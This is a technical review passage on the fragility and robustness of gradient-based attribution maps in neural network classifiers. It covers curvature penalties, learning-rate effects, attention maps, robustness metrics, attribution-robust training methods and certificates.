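The function f = x₁ + 10x₂x₃ has gradient (1, 0, 0) when x₂ and x₃ are both zero, so the first feature gets all the credit. Raising x₂ to 0.2 leaves the output unchanged because x₃ is still zero, but the gradient becomes (1, 0, 2), and the third feature now ranks highest. An attacker looks for directions like this, in which the output is flat but the gradient changes quickly.

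An attacker can make a large total change to an image by changing each pixel slightly. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 1/255 of its range moves the input a Euclidean distance of about 1.5. Nobody would notice this change, but multiplied by a large Hessian, it can produce a completely different attribution map.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same cause geometrically. Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, the gradient's direction changes sharply as an input moves along it. Attributions that average gradients, such as integrated gradients, are less vulnerable to this, but they can still be altered. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) perturbed ImageNet images to alter plain gradients and found that the same perturbations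 altered integrated gradients.

### Smoother activations and smaller weights

In a ReLU network, the Hessian of a class score is zero almost everywhere, and all the bending happens at the corners where units switch on or off. Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU:

softplus(u) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βu)).

The slope s of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is βs(1 − s), which is at most β/4. This maximum is 2.5 at β = 10 and 25 at β = 100. As β grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the maximum goes to infinity.

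The wolf score from the first example, min(1, 2s + 0.5m), shows the effect. It equals 1 − ReLU(1 − 2s − 0.5m). Two photographs with the same muzzle length, 0.4, but snow values of 0.39 and 0.41 lie on opposite sides of its corner.

| Function at the ceiling | Snow gradient at 0.39 | Snow gradient at 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

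The smoothing also changes the predictions. At β = 10, the two scores are 0.92 and 0.94 instead of 0.98 and 1.

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing the ReLUs with softplus after training, and only for computing the attribution. With β around 1, this largely undid their attacks. It takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image takes 10 to 50 of each. But the map then describes a different function from the one that made the prediction. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) put softplus with β = 1 into a trained ResNet-50, and its accuracy on a ten-class task fell from 77% to 10%, the level of random guessing. A network trained with softplus from the start reached 75%.

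Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore smooth the model during training. They also use weight decay, because curvature depends on the weights. For a single unit v · softplus(w · x), the norm of the Hessian is at most |v| ‖w‖² β/4. The incoming weights count twice because they determine both how fast the unit's slope changes and how strongly that slope affects the input gradient. For a fully connected softplus network with L layers, the bound is

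‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) Σₘ ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖,

where Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l and m runs from 1 to L. Halving all the weights of a three-layer network lowers the bound by a factor of at least 16. Dombrowski and colleagues also prove a version for ReLU networks that depends only on the weights.

On CIFAR-10, moderate weight decay made attributions more stable and slightly improved accuracy, while strong weight decay reduced accuracy sharply. Networks using softplus with β of 5 or 10 were about as accurate as those using ReLU. The table shows the correlation between attributions for clean and noisy images for an ordinary network and for one trained with weight decay, softplus and a penalty on the Hessian.

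| Attribution | Ordinary | All three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Input times gradient | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The last two methods use modified rules to pass importance back through the network, and they were fairly stable already.

The noise was random, although Dombrowski and colleagues call the noisy images adversarially perturbed. Random noise is a much easier test than an attack. If the Hessian had a single nonzero eigenvalue, a random step in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would typically shift the gradient only about 1/55 as far as the worst step of the same length. The results show stability under noise, and the bound gives some reason to expect that attacks would also do less damage.

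### Penalties on the Hessian

The Hessian penalty in the same paper is

ζ Σ ‖H(x)‖²,

summed over the training images, where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries and ζ plays the role of λ. Computing every entry would take one backward pass per pixel. Dombrowski and colleagues instead draw a random vector v with independent standard normal entries and use the fact that the average of ‖Hv‖² is ‖H‖². In the three-feature example, Hv = (0, 10v₃, 10v₂), so ‖Hv‖² averages 200, which is the sum of the squares of the Hessian's two nonzero entries. To get Hv, a program computes the gradient, takes its product with v and differentiates the result.

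Even a small ζ clearly improved stability, but a large one reduced accuracy. The penalty substantially lowered the Hessian norm but barely changed the size of the weights, so it was not just acting as weight decay. The penalty requires a smooth activation function such as softplus.

For the worst small change, only the Hessian's largest eigenvalue matters. Wang and colleagues show that, to first order, a step of length δ shifts the gradient by at most δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue. In the three-feature example, the eigenvalues are 10, −10 and 0, so a step of 0.2 can shift the gradient by at most 2, which is what happened. Their training penalty is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss. For ReLU networks they use the formula

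H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ,

where p is the vector of class probabilities and the columns of W are the input gradients of the class scores. The largest eigenvalue can be found from a matrix with one row per class, so CIFAR-10 needs a 10 × 10 matrix instead of one with 3,072 rows.

This formula contains only first derivatives, so it does not capture the jumps at the ReLU corners. With two classes, its largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇z‖², where z is the log-odds and p is the probability of one class, so the penalty is an input-gradient penalty that gives most weight to uncertain predictions.

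The penalty helped moderately. Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 2 to 16 units out of 255. Averaged over those limits, their scores correspond to a top-20 intersection of about 17% for an ordinary network's gradient maps and 23% with the penalty. The Spearman correlation rose from about 0.62 to 0.74. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, gave an intersection of 14% and a correlation of 0.67, but it beat the penalty on top-20 intersection under a second attack. An epoch took 0.18 hours with the penalty and 0.24 hours with adversarial training.

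### Separating curvature from gradient size

Drucker and Le Cun introduced the input-gradient penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez later used against adversarial examples. Networks trained with this penalty tend to have smaller Hessians, although it does not target curvature and a function with a gentle slope can still bend sharply.

Part of the reason is scale. Halving a model's output halves both its gradient and its Hessian but leaves the ranking of features unchanged, so an attack does just as much damage to the ranking. ExpO's stability metric has the same weakness. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the Hessian's norm by the gradient's:

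C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε),

where ‖H‖ is now the largest absolute eigenvalue and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the function is roughly quadratic nearby, a change d alters the gradient by at most about C(x)‖d‖ as a fraction of its length.

To reduce C, they limit each layer's contribution. Their activation function is softplus minus (ln 2)/β, where each layer learns its own β. The subtraction makes the function 0 at u = 0. As β approaches 0, the function becomes the straight line u/2, whereas ordinary softplus goes to infinity. They also rescale the weight matrices so that none can stretch its input, and let each normalisation layer learn a limit γ on how much it can amplify a signal. The penalty is a weighted sum of all the β and log γ values. It depends only on the network's parameters, so it needs no second differentiation and applies to the whole input space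 instead of just the training points.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | C | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
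| Input-gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |

The low-curvature network has a slightly larger gradient than the ordinary one but only a quarter of its normalised curvature, so the two can vary separately. A simpler method, softplus with weight decay, achieved the same curvature in less time. The new architecture is most useful when combined with a gradient penalty. Under the quadratic approximation, random noise of length 0.001 could change the ordinary network's gradient by up to 27% and the combined network's by up to 2.5%. Srinivas and colleagues measured an improvement of about this size with random noise.

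The gradient penalty also lowered C, even though dividing by the gradient's norm should cancel the penalty's effect on scale. The loss function probably explains much of this, because C for a classifier's loss still depends partly on the model's steepness as well as its curvature. If there are two classes and the log-odds z are linear in the input, the loss −log p has gradient −(1 − p)∇z and Hessian p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ, so C is about p‖∇z‖. A steeper model therefore has a higher C, although its gradient points in the same direction at every input and its ranking of features never changes.

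### The effect of the learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that ordinary training can produce stable attributions without a penalty term if the learning rate (the size of each training step) is large.

The first concerns curvature with respect to the weights. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½aw² for a single weight w, so that its curvature is a. A gradient descent step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηa)w, which is closer to zero only if a is less than 2/η. Training can therefore settle only in minima with curvature below 400 when η = 0.005, or below 4 when η = 0.5. An earlier theorem extends this to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step. It limits the total curvature with respect to the weights to 2/η.

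The second part connects weights to inputs. In the model z = wx, the derivative with respect to the weight is x and the derivative with respect to the input is w. Hence

(x²/w²)(∂z/∂x)² = (∂z/∂w)².

A similar inequality holds for deep networks, with a factor c that depends on the sizes of the weights and the signals in each layer. Together, the two parts limit the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian to about 2/(ηc).

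The argument applies when training is close to convergence, the loss is smooth, the learning rate is constant and c does not fall as the learning rate rises. In a small network trained on MNIST, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that c rose with the learning rate, and that attributions became more stable well before convergence. They used a slowly decaying learning rate and warn that the result may not hold for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

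The proof also has a gap, because reducing the upper limit on curvature does not guarantee lower curvature. If c is 1, a network trained with η = 0.005 could have a curvature of 3, far below its limit of 400, while one trained with η = 0.5 has a curvature of 4. The proof's justification is that the distance between the curvature and its limit shrinks as the learning rate rises, but that also happens in this example. The proof needs networks trained at small learning rates to stay near their limits. There is experimental evidence that they do for weight curvature, so the theory makes the effect plausible but does not establish it.

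The main experiments used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained each network to a similar training loss, then attacked 500 images per network. Their sensitivity score is 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the attribution maps before and after the attack, so it ignores changes in the map's overall magnitude. The table gives accuracy, then the sensitivity of the input gradient.

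| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate, no penalty | 77%, 0.61 | 67%, 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75%, 0.10 | 63%, 0.07 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84%, 0.11 | 74%, 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78%, 0.21 | 68%, 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79%, 0.30 | 66%, 0.10 |
| Large learning rate, no penalty | 83%, 0.10 | 73%, 0.07 |

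Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. For ResNet-50, the larger learning rate reduced sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, equivalent to a turn of about 6 degrees instead of 36. The penalty had nearly the same effect but took about four times the computation. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this penalty explicit curvature regularisation, but their formula is the squared norm of the input gradient, as in double backpropagation.

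For ResNet-50, the learning rate was 0.5 in the last row and 0.005 in all the others. They chose the small rate because several alternatives failed to train at larger ones. But a network with 77% accuracy is a weak baseline when a different learning rate gives 83%. For comparison, Srinivas and colleagues started all their networks at 0.1. The experiment shows that a very small learning rate can make attributions fragile and that a penalty can compensate, but not whether a penalty would still help a network trained at a well-chosen rate.

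A single large learning rate made transformer training diverge, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classifier, compared with 0.001 in the other rows. The transformer baseline was already quite stable, so there was less to gain.

Results on smaller datasets were mixed. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the larger learning rate reduced the gradient's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24 but slightly increased that of integrated gradients, from 0.11 to 0.14. The gradient penalty increased the gradient's sensitivity to 0.57. Learning rates just below the point where training diverges also gave worse results than somewhat lower ones.

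### Why attention maps behave differently

Many people read a transformer's attention weights as another kind of attribution, a map of what matters. In each attention layer, every image patch takes a weighted average of information from all the patches. A softmax function turns raw scores into the weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

If the scores of two patches differ by au, the first patch's attention weight is 1/(1 + e^(−au)), where u depends on the input and a on the layer's learned weights. The slope with respect to u is at most a/4, which is 0.25 for a = 1 and 2.5 for a = 10. Large learned weights therefore make attention more concentrated and more sensitive to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a higher learning rate increases these weights. A higher learning rate can therefore smooth the output while making the attention maps less stable.

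The general result uses entropy, which is highest when attention is spread evenly. If a layer's entropy cannot fall below a certain minimum, an attack can change its attention weights by only a limited amount. As that minimum approaches the entropy of perfectly even attention, the possible change shrinks to zero. A higher learning rate lowers the minimum, so an attack can change the weights more.

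They then replaced softmax with a version that does not force the weights to add up to 1. The table shows the sensitivity of five attention maps on Imagenette at each learning rate.

| Attention map | Softmax, small rate | Softmax, large rate | Unnormalised, small rate | Unnormalised, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Mean of all layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
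| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

Rollout and flow trace attention through successive layers. With softmax, the larger rate improved none of the maps and made rollout and flow much worse. Without normalisation, it improved three of the five maps, but the starting point was usually worse, and only the flow map ended up more stable than with softmax and the small rate. The improvement also depended on using the GELU activation function.

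At the small learning rate, the softmax network's attention was stable but almost uniform, with an average entropy of 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, so it carried very little information about the image. Softmax networks can still benefit from the larger learning rate. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the sensitivity of last-layer attention from 0.91 to almost zero, although rollout became slightly less stable.

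### What should count as unstable?

All these comparisons depend on how researchers measure a change in attribution. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that the usual measures exaggerate fragility because they ignore where pixels are. Suppose the top three pixels in one row of an image are numbers 10, 20 and 30, and after a small change to the image they are 11, 21 and 31. The top-3 intersection is zero, but a person looking at the two maps would see no difference. Measured this way, even random noise can look like a strong attack.

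They propose counting a top pixel as preserved if it lies within a small window around a top pixel in the other map. They also suggest choosing top pixels that are spread over the image, so that a single small region does not determine the score. In the example, a window that extends one pixel in each direction raises the score from 0% to 100%. A wide window, however, could hide a real shift in attribution from an object to the background beside it. The idea also has no obvious equivalent for patient records, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated.

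*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) objects to the choice of inputs instead. An attribution explains an output, so if a model gives quite different scores to two images that look alike to a person, their attributions should differ too. In one example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused the model to misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%.

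Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the attribution of x and those of inputs x̃ that satisfy two conditions:

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ,

where F is the raw score of the predicted class. To find such inputs, they train a separate image generator for each test image, which takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. The loss they print for the generator does not match this definition, because it is zero when the class score has dropped by δ or more, although the definition allows a change of at most δ.

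Kiourti and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of networks, one well trained and one stopped after an epoch or two. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, it ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, while an older sensitivity measure ranked them differently for each. They take this as evidence that their measure assesses the attribution method rather than the network. But the ranking could be consistent without being correct, because the measure uses plain distances, and a method whose attributions are small numbers could score well on every network for that reason alone.

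Similar outputs also do not guarantee that attributions should be similar. The wolf photographs with snow values of 0.39 and 0.41 have close enough scores to pass the test. The new measure would penalise the gradient method for the jump between their gradients, although the corner in the model causes that jump.

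## Training against worst-case changes in attributions

Curvature penalties smooth the model whether or not an attacker could exploit the curvature they remove. Another approach is to train the model to resist attribution attacks that are run during training. Adversarial training does the same for attacks on predictions, and the two methods are closely related.

### The two-step loop

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, minimise the average over the training data of

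ℓ(x, y) + λ · max over x′ ∈ N(x, ε) of s(IG(x, x′)).

N(x, ε) contains the inputs whose features each differ from x by at most ε. IG(x, x′) stands for the integrated gradients of the loss ℓ, with the training input x as the reference, so it divides the change in loss between x and x′ among the features. The function s turns these attributions into one number. Each training step has two parts:

1. **Attack.** The program starts at a random point near x and takes gradient steps that increase s(IG(x, x′)), returning to N(x, ε) whenever a step leaves it. The last point is x*.
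2. **Update.** The program holds x* fixed and changes the model's parameters to reduce ℓ(x, y) + λ s(IG(x, x*)).

On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps with 10 integration points each, and the update used another 50 points. One training step therefore needed about 450 input gradients per image and had to differentiate each of them again.

IG-NORM is the simpler version. It sets s to the 1-norm, which is the sum of the attributions' absolute values. IG-SUM-NORM sets λ to 1 and s to the sum of the attributions plus β times their 1-norm.

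Neither version penalises exactly the change in the attribution map. IG-NORM, like ExpO's stability penalty, penalises a steep function even if its gradient is the same everywhere.

### The link to adversarial training

By completeness, the attributions in IG(x, x′) add up to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). If s is the plain sum and λ is 1, the objective becomes

ℓ(x) + max [ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)] = max ℓ(x′),

which is the objective of ordinary adversarial training. IG-SUM-NORM is therefore adversarial training with an extra penalty on the 1-norm.

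The 1-norm is stronger because attributions of opposite sign cancel in a sum. Take the loss 0.1 + 0.1 sin(100(x₁ − x₂)) at a point where x₁ = x₂, and let each feature move by up to 0.1. The loss can't rise by more than 0.1, so adversarial training has little to correct. But at that point the slope of the loss is 10 in x₁ and −10 in x₂. Raising both features by 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged and gives attributions of 1 and −1, which sum to 0 but have a 1-norm of 2.

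This difference disappears in a one-layer network. Suppose the loss is g(−y w·x), where y is 1 or −1 and g is differentiable, convex and never decreasing, as in logistic regression. The worst perturbation moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so no attributions cancel. With λ = 1, Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that IG-NORM and adversarial training both minimise the sum over training examples of

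g(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For w = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation adds 0.3 to the argument of g under either objective.

The framework also includes the input-gradient penalty of Drucker and Le Cun, which results from approximating the integral with a single point at x.

### Results and an unfinished optimisation

The table compares the methods on MNIST and on Flower, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of flower. The last two columns measure how similar integrated-gradients maps remain after an attribution attack, with k = 100 for MNIST and k = 1,000 for Flower.

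| Data | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-k intersection | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 46.6% | 0.18 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.4% | 92.5% | 62.6% | 0.24 |
| MNIST | IG-NORM | 98.7% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 0.28 |
| MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.3% | 88.2% | 72.5% | 0.31 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.50 |
| Flower | Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% | 0.78 |
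| Flower | IG-NORM | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% | 0.76 |
| Flower | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% | 0.80 |

On Flower, adversarial training alone produced most of the improvement, and IG-SUM-NORM added about 10 points. The Flower test set has only 136 images, so the accuracies of 86.8%, 83.8% and 82.4% correspond to 118, 114 and 112 correct answers.

Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training did not minimise the penalty effectively. When training on MNIST stopped, the prediction loss was about 1, but the 1-norm of the attributions was still between 10 and 20. They suspect that second derivatives are numerically unstable in deep networks, or that common architectures are unsuited to stable attributions. Training became very unstable as networks got deeper and failed to converge when λ was too large. The table therefore shows results from partial optimisation, and minimising the objective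 more fully might improve them.

### Aligning the gradient with the image

Later methods differ mainly in what they try to keep fixed under attack. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, train the gradient to resemble the image. Let g(x) be the gradient of the correct class's score. They use the triangle inequality to show that

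max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ 2 max ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε,

where both maxima are over changes δ no longer than ε. If the gradient stays close to the image and the image hardly changes, the gradient hardly changes either. But the same argument works for any target map that changes slowly with the input, even one that is zero everywhere. The bound gives no reason to prefer the image as the target.

Their penalty is log(1 + exp(d(g, x) − d(g′, x))), where g′ is the gradient for the highest-scoring wrong class and d is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a gradient and the image x. The penalty is low when g points in the same direction as the image and g′ doesn't.

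On CIFAR-10, the top-k intersection under attack was 40% with ordinary training, 69% with adversarial training and 93% with alignment. Accuracy was 95.3%, 87.3% and 89.8%, respectively. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adversarial training made attributions less stable, lowering the intersection from 60% to 40%, while alignment gave 61%.

On Flower, alignment scored 80% and adversarial training 81%. IG-SUM-NORM scored only 66%, but Singh and colleagues took that figure from the earlier paper, which used a smaller network. Adversarial training alone scored 56% on that smaller network, so the architecture made more difference than the penalty.

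Alignment is questionable when the brightest part of an image is not the object. For a dark wolf in snow, the target map has its largest values on the snow. Black pixels have a value of zero, so they add nothing to the alignment, whatever their gradients are.

Singh and colleagues also used attributions to draw boxes around birds in photographs. On ResNet-50, their training raised the share of acceptable boxes from 50% to 83% when the boxes came from gradient maps. The share fell from 60% to 59% with class activation maps, an older heatmap method that the training did not align with the image. On VGG, the share rose by about 4 points with both kinds of map.

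### A general framework

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, write the penalty as

λ · max over x̃ of d(S(x̃), Sᵀ(x)),

where S is any differentiable attribution method, d is a measure of dissimilarity, and Sᵀ is a target map. The target is usually the attribution for the original input, but an annotator could supply one instead. With the right choices of S and d, the framework reproduces IG-NORM and the alignment method.

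They set d to (1 − r)/2, where r is the Pearson correlation between two integrated-gradients maps. One version, AAT, adds this penalty to the ordinary loss. Another, AdvAAT, searches for perturbations that also raise the prediction loss.

The results for AAT show that stable attributions don't guarantee stable predictions. On Restricted ImageNet, AAT raised the top-k intersection from 8% to 91% with an accuracy of 88.4%, but accuracy fell to 0.02% under an attack on the predictions. Accuracy under such attacks was below 1% on four of the five datasets. AdvAAT reached similar attribution stability on Restricted ImageNet, with 61.1% accuracy under attack.

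This is probably consistent with completeness because correlation ignores scale. Completeness implies that a large change in the output requires a large change in the attributions, but that change can be in scale alone. If an attack shrinks four attributions from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the correlation is still 1, but the output has fallen from 10 above the reference to 1 above it.

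Ivankay and colleagues also found that stability depends heavily on a network's initial weights. They trained networks on MNIST from seven kinds of initial weights and attacked the networks' gradient maps. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed between 98.8% and 99.2%, but the top-k intersection ranged from 0.09 to 0.27. With AAT, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.39. A difference of a few points between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is more stable, unless researchers repeat the training.

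The class scores of a ReLU network have no useful second derivatives, so the attack uses those of softplus instead. The attack's strength, and therefore the measured stability, varies considerably with the softplus parameter β. Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid this substitution by attributing the log probability instead of the class score, because the log probability has nonzero second derivatives even in a ReLU network.

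### Treating classes and features differently

Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, add two penalties to adversarial training. One is lower when attributions are concentrated on a few pixels for the correct class and spread evenly for the most likely wrong class.

The other depends on each pixel's original attribution A and its change ΔA under attack. If A and ΔA have opposite signs, the penalty is |ΔA|. If they have the same sign, so that the change strengthens the original attribution, the penalty is |A · ΔA|. The aim is to protect important pixels most, but an attack can make an unimportant pixel look important at little penalty. For example, if two pixels have attributions of 0.5 and 0.1, raising the smaller one to 0.6 reverses their order at a penalty of only 0.05, while lowering the larger one to zero incurs a penalty of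 0.5.

Combining the penalties did better than IG-SUM-NORM on all four datasets. The top-k intersection rose from 72.5% to 81.0% on MNIST and from 66.3% to 69.5% on Flower. Each penalty alone gave a smaller gain. Training took at most 20% to 25% longer.

### Keeping the top features on top

People usually look at only a few top-ranked features. Measures such as Euclidean distance count all features equally, so an attribution map can change little by these measures and still have different features at the top. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes R2ET, a method that trains models to keep the ranking stable.

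Let h(x, i, j) be the gradient for feature i minus the gradient for feature j, where i ranks higher at x. The thickness of the pair is

E over x′ of [∫₀¹ 1[h(x(t), i, j) ≥ 0] dt], with x(t) = (1 − t)x + t x′.

The bracket 1[…] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so thickness is the probability that i still ranks at least as high as j at a random point between x and a nearby input x′. If the gap falls linearly from 0.2 at x to −0.2 at x′, feature i leads for half the path and the thickness for that x′ is 0.5.

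The 0-or-1 condition gives no useful gradient, so they replace it with the gap itself and average over all pairs of a top-k feature and a lower-ranked one. They then derive a lower bound for each pair,

h(x, i, j) − (ε/2) ‖Hᵢ(x) − Hⱼ(x)‖,

where Hᵢ is row i of the input Hessian. A wide gap and low curvature both raise this bound, so the training loss is

prediction loss − λ₁ Σ h(x, i, j) + λ₂ ‖H(x)‖.

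R2ET does not have to search for an attack at each training step. However, the bound uses the Hessian only at x, so it can fail if the curvature is greater nearby. Scaling up every gradient also widens the gap without making the ranking harder to attack.

The table shows the percentage of the top k features that stayed in the top k after an attack on the ranking, with k = 8 for the three tabular datasets and k = 50 for the others. The models for MNIST and the brain-network graphs compare two inputs at a time.

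| Data | Ordinary | Softplus | Hessian penalty | Adversarial | R2ET | R2ET without Hessian term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (tabular) | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 |
| Bank (tabular) | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS (tabular) | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| MNIST (images) | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 85.7 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 61.6 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
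| ADHD (brain networks) | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 71.6 | 60.7 |
| BP (brain networks) | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 70.9 |

R2ET's clearest success is on the ADHD data. On images, most of its benefit seems to come from the Hessian term, since a Hessian penalty alone did about as well. On tabular data, replacing ReLU with softplus beat the full method every time. Chen, Guo and colleagues explain the uneven results by noting that R2ET doesn't optimise thickness directly. The models with the greatest measured thickness consistently had the most stable rankings.

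The adversarial column is a weak test of that approach. To save time, the training used a single-step search for each perturbation, and it required the model only to predict correctly at the perturbed point, not to keep its ranking.

A model can also look stable simply because the attack maximised the wrong quantity. An attack that maximised the squared distance between attribution maps left 81.1% of the ordinary ADHD network's top features in place, but the ranking attack left only 45.5%.

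### What a certificate covers

Every score so far comes from a search that may have missed the worst perturbation. A certificate instead limits how much any perturbation of a given size can change the attributions. Published certificates differ in what they guarantee.

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) bounds how much the input gradient can change when an attacker alters the input or the model's parameters by a limited amount. It propagates intervals through the forward and backward passes, as the certified form of R4 does. The bounds are differentiable, so training can reduce them. The method produced certificates on all six datasets tested.

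*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) approximates the attribution to first order. Under this approximation, the largest change for a step of length ε is ε times the largest singular value of the attribution's derivative. A stricter version also requires the predicted label to stay the same. The approximation can fail at a sharp corner. In the wolf example, the gradient and its derivative are both zero at a snow value of 0.41 and a muzzle length of 0.4, so the bound is zero. But lowering the snow value by 0.02 changes the gradient to (2, 0.5).

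Other certificates apply to an attribution averaged over noisy copies of the input. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) certifies how many of the top K features must stay in the top K. It extends a known result about Gaussian noise. If a score between 0 and 1 has average *a* under noise of standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance ρ keeps that average between Φ(Φ⁻¹(*a*) − ρ/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(*a*) + ρ/σ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. With ρ/σ = 0.5, a feature averaging 0.9 stays above 0.78 and one averaging 0.6 stays below 0.78, so their order cannot change. In practice, the averages come from random samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

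*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) smooths attributions with uniform noise. Its robustness guarantee depends on an upper limit on the size of the attributions and becomes trivial if that limit is extremely large.

None of these certificates concerns faithfulness, and a constant attribution would pass them all.

### Are stable attributions more faithful?

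Chen, Wu and colleagues concede that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct, but they argue that nobody should trust a model whose attributions are brittle. They also think their training could plausibly remove shortcuts, though they did not test this. Stability alone would not remove them, since a model can rely on a shortcut in the same way for every input.

Sarkar and colleagues compared their attribution maps with those of an ordinary network and asked ten people which map was truest to the object. On the Flower dataset, seven of the ten chose the new method's maps. These checks measure how closely the maps resemble an ordinary network's and how plausible they look to people, but they don't measure faithfulness.

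In *Robust Ranking Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) use three deletion tests: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the smallest share of top features whose removal changes the predicted class. They report that R2ET's explanations are faithful, though these tests also have the missing-input problem.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies sparsity in attributions. The one-layer objective above shows why adversarial training makes attributions sparse. Its derivative with respect to a positive weight wᵢ is g′ · (ε − y xᵢ), where g′ is the slope of g. If the average of y xᵢ, weighted by g′, is below ε, training lowers the weight towards zero. With ε = 0.1, the model drops a feature whose average is 0.05, although ordinary training might keep it. In this case the sparse attribution is also faithful, because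 a feature with zero weight has no effect on the output.

Chalasani and colleagues found in experiments that adversarial training also makes the attributions of deep networks sparser, with little loss of accuracy. Sparsity alone does not show that these attributions are faithful to the network.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) provide more direct evidence in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. They ranked pixels by the size of the input gradient and made two versions of each dataset, one keeping only the top-ranked pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked ones. They trained a new network on each version and compared the accuracies. The top-ranked pixels were often no more informative than the bottom-ranked ones when the gradients came from ordinary models, but were clearly more informative when the gradients came from adversarially trained models.

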